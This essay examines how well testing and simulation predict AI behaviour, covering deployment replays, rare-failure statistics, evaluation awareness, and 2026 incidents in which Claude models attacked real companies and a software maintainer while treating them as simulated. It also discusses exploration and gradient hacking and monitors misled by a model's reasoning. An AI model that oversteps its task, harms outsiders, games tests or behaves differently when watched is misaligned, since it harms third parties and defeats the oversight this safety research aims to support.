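Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

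The preregistered test was harder to pass. If p is the forecast and q is the proportion of replies that actually misbehaved, each forecast gets the score

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

The simulation beat the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (lower is better). The score gives most weight to common behaviours, and the large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled the large loss on fabricated facts. The simulation's forecasts were off by a smaller factor than the assumption's in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

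The method is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. With that accuracy, a developer can tell whether a behaviour is likely to happen ten times or a thousand times in a million replies. This accuracy is good evidence against the strong form of premise 2, at least for behaviours this common.

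People outside the company can run a weaker version of this test. The researchers repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the researchers could still use the forecasts to pick the better of two models about 64% of the time.

### Errors from an imitated environment

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated replies would have found it before that release, although the researchers only checked this afterwards. For GPT-5.4, the real rate was about 21 times the forecast.

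To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on real users' conversations with it. The model and the conversation histories were now correct, so any large difference from the real rates had to come from the environment the model ran in. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem because when a model searches the web or opens a file, its reply depends on what comes back, and the page or file may have changed since the original conversation. An imperfect copy of the browser would be especially likely to affect calculator hacking, in which a model misuses a browser.

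The difficulty is greater for coding agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in one task. Testers can't safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, because it could do the damage they are trying to forecast. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulating model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only network access.

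They then showed a judge, also a language model, one real run and one simulated run of the same task. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool-playing model had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all the extra help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the tool-playing model were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. A simulation can also look right but lack something that the tested model would exploit, as Soares's virtual circuit board would have lacked radio. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real use, which is more reassuring than the judge's results.

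OpenAI has kept using the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A critic's post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that misbehaviour fell much further on a purpose-built test, from 55.4% to zero. That test imitated an earlier security incident, so the developers had a particular reason to fix what it measured. The smaller improvement in the simulation is probably a better guide to Astra's behaviour in ordinary work.

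### Whether the model recognises the replay

The simulated conversations looked like real use. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. For traditional tests the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

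*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied behaved differently in safety tests than in comparable real use. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the signs that a model is being tested. But ordinary conversations seldom include the situations people worry about most, and even a perfectly realistic replay will usually miss a failure that is rare enough.

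### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, independently, and that testers run it N times without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

At the usual 95% level of confidence, the testers can rule out any p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest rate they can't rule out satisfies e^(−pN) = 0.05, so pN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and

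p ≈ 3/N

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, because that result doesn't show that the treatment never causes it.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 15,000 |
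| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column is an upper limit. The true number may well be zero, but the test result alone doesn't show that. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour with that frequency has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200,000 runs. If a disaster happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. In a billion conversations, it would happen about 100 times.

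More generally, after N test runs without a failure, the expected number of failures in M real uses could still be as high as 3M/N. If developers test a model as many times as people will later use it, that limit is three failures, which is much too weak a guarantee when the failure must not happen even once. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take 300 times as many tests as uses.

The rule also assumes that the runs represent real use and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half, the limit doubles to 6/N.

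### Limits that software engineers found in 1993

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Seeing a single failure would therefore take an average of about 1.1 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

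The requirement isn't excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the standard that airliners must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because common faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that engineers tested for nearly twelve times as long between the 40th and 130th failures as before the 40th.

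A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long period of running without failure after each one. Retraining an AI model to remove a failure changes weights throughout the model, so the developer can't simply count the earlier version's successful runs as evidence that the new version is reliable.

AI developers do have an advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run many copies of a model at once and needn't wait for events to happen in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could meet their standard after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. But a widely used AI model receives an enormous number of inputs a day.

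Neither paper concluded that knowledge of the software would provide the assurance that testing doesn't, even though engineers could read every line of it. Butler and Finelli also considered designs in which several separately written programs vote, and found that nobody could justify the assumption that the programs fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining tests with knowledge of a system's structure and good engineering practice would help, but not enough. A defender of the argument therefore can't assume that understanding an AI would provide the missing assurance.

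### Looking for rare failures more efficiently

Testers can do better than the rule of three if they don't sample at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method called importance sampling. The researchers make an unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful replies often, and collect replies from it. They then multiply each harmful reply by a weight:

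weight = probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe model

Suppose 400 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated rate for the real model is 0.4/100,000, or 4 in a million. Random sampling would need 250,000 replies on average to produce one such failure. In the researchers' tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, a smaller reduction than in this example.

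The method works because developers can calculate exactly how likely a model is to write any given text, even if they don't know why. But it estimates the risk only for a particular question, so somebody still has to think of the question. It will also tend to miss any kind of harm that the unsafe version hardly ever produces.

Other methods use some information from inside the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to spot unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards a rare failure, and devotes more of its samples to them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) warns that existing estimators are fragile for the rarest events and may wrongly put their probability at zero, which is the worst error for safety.

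### Calculating from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, wants to estimate how often a network will fail without running it at all. The idea is easiest to see with a single neuron. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently on a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It computes

z = 3x₁ + 4x₂

and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Since z also follows a bell curve, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5, its average output is

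5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

The average output can be calculated directly from the weights 3 and 4. Estimating it by averaging the outputs from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03.

A second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve. But each neuron in a wide network adds up many of these inputs, and the sum usually comes close to following a bell curve. ARC's method tracks, from layer to layer, the averages of the neurons' outputs, how the outputs vary together and, for more accuracy, how far they depart from a bell curve. These quantities are called cumulants.

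*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wide network's expected output can be estimated with less computation than sampling when its weights are random. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of layers.) For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the paper's method reduces the computation by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current software often takes longer to run than sampling.

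The results for rare events matter more for safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always produce no events, which by the rule of three would show only that the probability was below about 1 in 1,900.

Nobody would have to understand the network for this to work. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contrasts the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks with ARC's aim, an explanation that an algorithm can use to make estimates. If ARC succeeded, a computer could predict an AI's rarest failures from its structure even if nobody could say how the AI worked. That would meet the need behind premise 2 without the understanding that the premise requires. ARC also hopes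 to train models to minimise the estimated risk of catastrophe, so that they would learn to avoid disasters that never occurred during training.

So far the proof and the main experiments cover only untrained networks. Training selects weights for how well they work together, which can make complicated departures from a bell curve important. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which departures to track and updating that advice after every step of training. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder.

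Describing the inputs is another obstacle. Wu and colleagues could use a simple formula, but a language model's inputs are whatever people type, and developers know those only from samples of past conversations.

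## Systems that behave differently when tested

Developers can use a test to predict how a model will behave in real use only if being tested doesn't change its behavior. Concrete and uranium behave the same either way, but a language model reads a description of its situation before it acts and may conclude from it that it is being tested. This conclusion is called evaluation awareness, whether or not it is correct.

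### Why more tests don't help

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability a when it takes its situation for a test, and with probability b when it takes it for real use. It recognises a share s of the tests as tests, and mistakes a share f of real situations for tests. The rates of misbehaviour are then

test rate = s·a + (1 − s)·b

real rate = f·a + (1 − f)·b

and the difference between them is

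real rate − test rate = (s − f)(b − a)

The test predicts real behaviour if either bracket is zero. The first is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, which means it can't tell them apart. The second is zero if the model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If a model can tell tests from real use and acts differently in them, the test gives the wrong rate. More test runs don't correct this error, because the number of runs doesn't appear in the formula.

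| Model | s | f | a | b | Test rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better when it suspects a test | 95% | 5% | 0 | 1% | 0.05% | 0.95% |
| Can't tell tests from real use | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Acts the same either way | 95% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Behaves worse when it suspects a test | 95% | 5% | 1% | 0 | 0.95% | 0.05% |

A million test runs of the first model would measure its test rate to within about 0.005 percentage points, but its rate in real use would still be 19 times as high. The last model might misbehave only because it classifies the situation as one where nobody can get hurt. Training could produce either habit in a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

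### Diesel cars and inflation

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software checked for signs of an official emissions test, such as wheels that turned while the steering wheel stayed still. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides when the controls were cut back. A laboratory could have repeated the official test many times without detecting these excess emissions.

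Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They didn't have to read the software or know why the emissions rose, which supports the view that a better test can substitute for understanding. But Volkswagen's software recognised tests by a few crude signs, all of which were absent when the cars were tested on the road. A language model can use anything in its input as a sign that it is being tested. An inspector could also have found Volkswagen's trick in the code, because programmers had written it as an explicit rule, but nobody writes such a rule into a neural network.

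The economist Robert Lucas described a version of the problem that involves no cheating. He argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when a government adopts a policy based on a model of them. Suppose that unemployment u depends on inflation π and on the inflation e that people expect, all in per cent:

u = 6 − 0.5(π − e)

Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products and hire more workers. Suppose inflation varies around 2% for years and people expect 2%. An economist who looks only at the records will find that u = 7 − 0.5π, where u is the unemployment rate and π is the inflation rate, and will predict that 6% inflation would lower unemployment to 4%. But if the government acts on this prediction and holds inflation at 6%, people come to expect 6%, unemployment returns to 6%, and the formula no longer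 holds, even though it fitted every past observation.

Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and how they form expectations, because a change of policy should not alter these. This calls for understanding people's goals and beliefs, without requiring knowledge of their brains. AI developers face the same problem when they keep retraining a model until it passes a test, because passing may then no longer predict good behavior as it did before.

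### What Hubinger trusts a test to show

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, asked in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) what would have to be true for different kinds of tests to be reliable. He separates capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. For example, a developer might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and whether it ever would.

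| Kind of test | What it can measure | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model as it is | Capability or inclination | The model doesn't game the test |
| First train it on the task by rewarding success | Mainly capability | It doesn't avoid successful attempts on purpose |
| First train it on worked examples of the task | Capability | It can't control how training changes it |
| Examine how well people understand it | Possibly inclination | Unknown |

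Hubinger doesn't expect the simplest kind of test to be reliable for advanced models, because a model that recognises the test can give whatever answer suits it. Training the model on the task makes it harder to hide an ability. If the training only rewards success, the model could still hide the ability by never succeeding, which leaves nothing to reward. This is called exploration hacking. Training on worked examples removes that option, because the model learns to copy successes that people supply. To resist, it would have to control how the training changes its weights, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that developers can probably rely on tests that train on worked examples until models are well beyond human ability, unless developers let a model edit its own weights or keep a record of its commitments.

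The more trustworthy tests involve training a model to attempt a task, after which developers can no longer observe whether it would have attempted the task unprompted. Hubinger therefore hoped for tests based on understanding the model, but he wrote only "???" for the assumption those tests would need.

A capability test can still show that a weak model is safe, because a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever it is inclined to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, are less confident that tests can show this. They accept that evaluators may be able to show what a malicious user could do with a model, since evaluators can use versions without safety training and train them further. But they see no way at present to show that evaluators have drawn out everything a model could do when acting on its own. They want regulators to make developers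 publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

### How often models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. If one of each were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher likelihood 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI using tools than on transcripts of conversations.

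A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so these scores are evidence only about the first bracket of the formula. Hsu and Arnesen found a gap between safety tests and real use, which suggests that the second bracket isn't zero either.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for evidence of test awareness. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity during a test, and a judge scores how strongly it shows awareness of the test, from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness seems connected to a particular choice the model made. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this score, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic's published results give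 little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse. A developer can't work out from the share of affected transcripts how to correct the test results.

### Real systems that models called simulated

In the incidents of 2026, models behaved badly while treating real systems as part of a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave well.

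*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents involving four Claude models and seven test runs. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional organisation's network. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look and said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

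Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model checked whether the internet it had reached was real and concluded that somebody had built a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but usually carried on when researchers reran it from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5, which worried the company most, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation while publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed.

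Anthropic said in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the incident it clearly said the system was real for only about 1% of its actions.

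The researchers also went back to a point just before the model committed to the harmful plan, changed what it had read, and let it continue. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without the signs. When a single line stated outright that the target was a live public system, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

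Reminding the model to deal only with the systems named in its task also worked, but not for long. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July, in which testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended limits, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

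*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute replayed this case. In a long task, software periodically replaces the model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 steps while another AI, without internet access, imitated the outside world. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

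After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was outside its task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, though the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

An instruction stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs, after 16 facts had failed to stop it in any. This fits Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which advises outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

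It fits less well with the effect of Anthropic's single line, which was also a statement of fact. The two experiments used different incidents, and the line was among the last things the model read, while the 16 statements were part of a long summary. The reminder lost half its effect in three steps, which suggests that position matters a good deal, but neither group tested whether position explains the difference.

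Like Mythos 5, other models acted in ways that didn't match their answers. Six of the seven models in the institute's main comparison often continued an attack that, when asked, they said would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. Interviewing a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing it at work, just as Claude's explanation that it carries the one was a poor guide to how it adds.

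### What the replays imply about testing

This partly supports the case for simulation. If Mythos 5 attacks regardless of what it learns about the target, then a and b are nearly equal, and a simulated test should predict what it does to real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 behaved the worst, trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs.

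Developers could in principle have found this out before release. Anthropic says its tests missed the behavior because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The main failure with Mythos 5, then, was that nobody had thought of this scenario, and even a perfectly disguised test of something else would not have helped.

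With newer models, evaluation awareness makes the results much harder to interpret. Anthropic built its own simulated version of the exercise, and the two organisations' results for four Claude models are far apart:

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
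| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The figures differ partly because Anthropic's category includes faking an identity and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, somebody who saw only the institute's figures might think that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem by Mythos 5.1, a conclusion the company's own figures don't support. Mythos 5 did worst of the four models in both tests, so a simulation may be better at finding the most dangerous model than at estimating how often it will do harm.

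Awareness can also bias such figures in either direction. In Anthropic's version, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better among real people, which would make 31% and 33% too high. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, and in the replays the suspicion generally led models not to attack. Their low attack rates may therefore be too low, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

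### More realistic tests

Testers can try to make s equal to f by removing the signs of a test, as OpenAI nearly did by replaying real conversations. Removing these signs is harder when a model uses tools over many hours. In the institute's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the tools' responses were fabricated.

A test in real surroundings would be the most realistic. Since the incidents, however, Anthropic has asked outside testers to block internet access by default. This is clearly right for safety, but it gives a model one more sign that it is being tested.

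Hubinger's essay includes an argument that tests can be only so realistic. Verifying something is often easier than producing it. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. No one has published the primes, but anyone who had them could check them instantly. A model that misbehaved only after seeing them would pass every test, because the testers couldn't show them to it. This example is contrived, and the model would behave well in nearly all real use. But a cautious model could also wait for some other sign that testers can't fake, such as real control of something important.

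A model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation may still do harm outside one, because models also mistake real situations for simulated ones, as the incidents show. This makes imperfect realism a more serious problem. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI, whose models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of real work inside the company. Suppose that a model acts harmfully in 30% of the tempting situations it takes for simulations and in none that it takes for real. If it mistakes 0.76% of real tempting situations for simulations, it will act harmfully in roughly 1 in 440 of them.

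### Checks on internal states

Developers could instead examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has identified its situation as a test. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found weak signs that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. One of the tools translates internal activity into ordinary sentences, which can include fabricated claims. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience with them.

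That reasoning can also mislead. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because, based on the model's reasoning, it treated everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In this case, the monitor worked better with the behavioural evidence alone.

Interpretability is more useful when researchers combine it with a test. They can find the activity inside a model that marks a situation as a test, suppress it, and rerun the test. If they have found the right activity, the model will act as though the situation were real, and the change in its behaviour is an estimate of b − a, the quantity that cheema found missing. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour increased in some tests.

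The method requires some mechanistic understanding, but far less than it would take to explain how the model plans or writes code. Developers would need to know which internal activity represents the model's belief that it is being tested, and whether suppressing that activity removes the belief or only makes the model less likely to mention it.

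## Predicting a system more capable than its overseers

Studying how an AI works and running it in simulated surroundings are both ways of trying to predict what it will do. Some critics think neither method can work on an AI more capable than its overseers. They argue from the AI's superior ability, from a theorem about computer programs, or from processes whose outcome can be learned only by running every step. Writers often treat these as one argument, but each concerns a different limit on prediction.

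### Predicting a better chess player

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a greater-than-human intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to know exactly what it would do next.

The essay *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue made could play as well as it did, by making the predicted moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted every move.

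This limits only what people can work out for themselves. If nothing in a chess program is random, a programmer can predict its move by running a second copy on the same position. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by limiting the claim to predictions "without machine aid". The argument therefore counts against using understanding to forecast each action, but not against using simulation.

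Deep Blue's programmers could still predict that it would usually win. The essay illustrates how someone can be sure of the result but not of the moves with a hypothetical spectator who gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

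A strange move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the spectator has probably missed something. This makes a more capable system hard to oversee, because an overseer who vetoes every action that looks wrong will veto some of the best ones, and one who approves them all provides no check.

### Whether predicting the outcome is enough

A forecast that the better player will win assumes a fair starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* rates AlphaZero, a later chess program, at about 3,500 on the Elo scale and a grandmaster at about 2,500. On this scale, a player rated A should score, on average,

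1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

against a player rated B, so AlphaZero should score about 99.7%. The same post estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500, which reverses the odds. This is a rough calculation, and a program trained to play without a queen would probably do better. Still, it suggests that overseers can sometimes predict that a capable system will *fail*, if it starts with too little. The difficulty is that an AI may be able to obtain more, as one of Anthropic's models did when it collected passwords during a test.

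The forecast also depends on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the goal of winning into the program, but training doesn't show developers what goals a model has, if any.

Even when people know a system's goal, they may care how the system reaches it. Nobody minds if Deep Blue sacrifices a bishop in a game it wins. But if a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, the AI could do so by treating patients faster or by making the list harder to join. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes this as a major challenge with a misaligned superintelligence, because people could predict its success but not its specific actions.

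For safety, then, overseers mainly need to predict what will *not* happen along the way, and they can sometimes do so without foreseeing the system's actions. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A spending limit supports the same kind of prediction about an AI. Such predictions become harder as people give a system more ways to affect the world.

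AI is unusually easy to oversee in mathematics, because people or computers can check a finished proof line by line without having predicted what the AI would write. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 papers released by OpenAI whose ideas mathematicians had yet to understand. A reliable check for harm would be just as useful, but no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will cause harm.

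### A proof that no program can detect all harm

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program C that takes the code of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own code. If H outputs yes, C runs forever, and if H outputs no, C stops. When C receives its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

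Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to prove another. Suppose that a program called Harm could always tell whether a program R, given an input D, would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    1. run T on I
    2. do something that harms people
```

T runs in isolation, so step 1 harms nobody. HaltHarm goes on to step 2 and harms people if T stops on I, but never reaches step 2 if T runs forever. Harm would therefore output yes for HaltHarm exactly when T stops on I, so it could be used to solve the halting problem. No program can solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

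Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that its input would include the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm could contain such a machine by letting it run only when it would do no harm.

The proof is sound, and it covers any procedure a computer could carry out, whether the procedure analyses the program or simulates it. It also assumes that Harm receives a complete description of the world as part of D, and that somebody has already defined "harm" exactly. Real developers have the program's code but neither of the others, so they would struggle to predict harm long before the theorem applied.

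### Proving one program safe

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about *every* program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that developers need to know about the particular program they are going to run. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

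A checker may also cover many programs if it can answer "don't know". Developers would run only the programs it approves, which would mean rejecting some safe ones. Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, objected in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that nobody would know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. But developers could set a deadline and treat any program the checker hasn't approved by then as unsafe.

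Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with very small Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A machine with two symbols and five internal states needs only ten instructions. When they wrote, about 40 of these machines appeared to run forever, but nobody had proved it.

Since then, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has settled every case with a computer-checked proof. Of the 181,385,789 machines considered, general methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would take over 10³³ seconds to get there, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Step-by-step simulation could never have revealed the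 loop, so predicting the machine's behavior required some understanding of it.

The proof also shows that any five-state machine that stops when started on a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps. Anyone can now find out whether such a machine stops by running it for that many steps. Without the theorem, a long run that hadn't stopped would not have shown that the machine never stops.

With six states the problem is much harder. One machine, Antihydra, in effect repeats a calculation that starts from 8. It multiplies an even number by 3/2, and it triples an odd number, subtracts 1 and halves the result:

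8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, …

Antihydra stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but Blanchard and colleagues had no proof that it never happens. The bbchallenge wiki, which tracks the search, listed 608 undecided six-state machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once.

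For most safety purposes, odds like Antihydra's would be more than good enough. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. But an estimate's reliability depends on its assumptions, and Blanchard and colleagues mention that bad probabilistic models can assign a 100% chance of stopping to machines that provably never stop.

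CSER also disputed the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, because engineers could build one without that ability. This objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because AI coding agents now routinely write and run new programs. Developers can still limit how long those programs run.

### Stopping a program after a fixed time

The halting problem arises because a program might run forever. To find out whether a program does something harmful within a million steps, a tester can run it in isolation for that many steps and observe what it does. A time limit therefore makes the question decidable, provided the tester can recognise harm and supply the right inputs.

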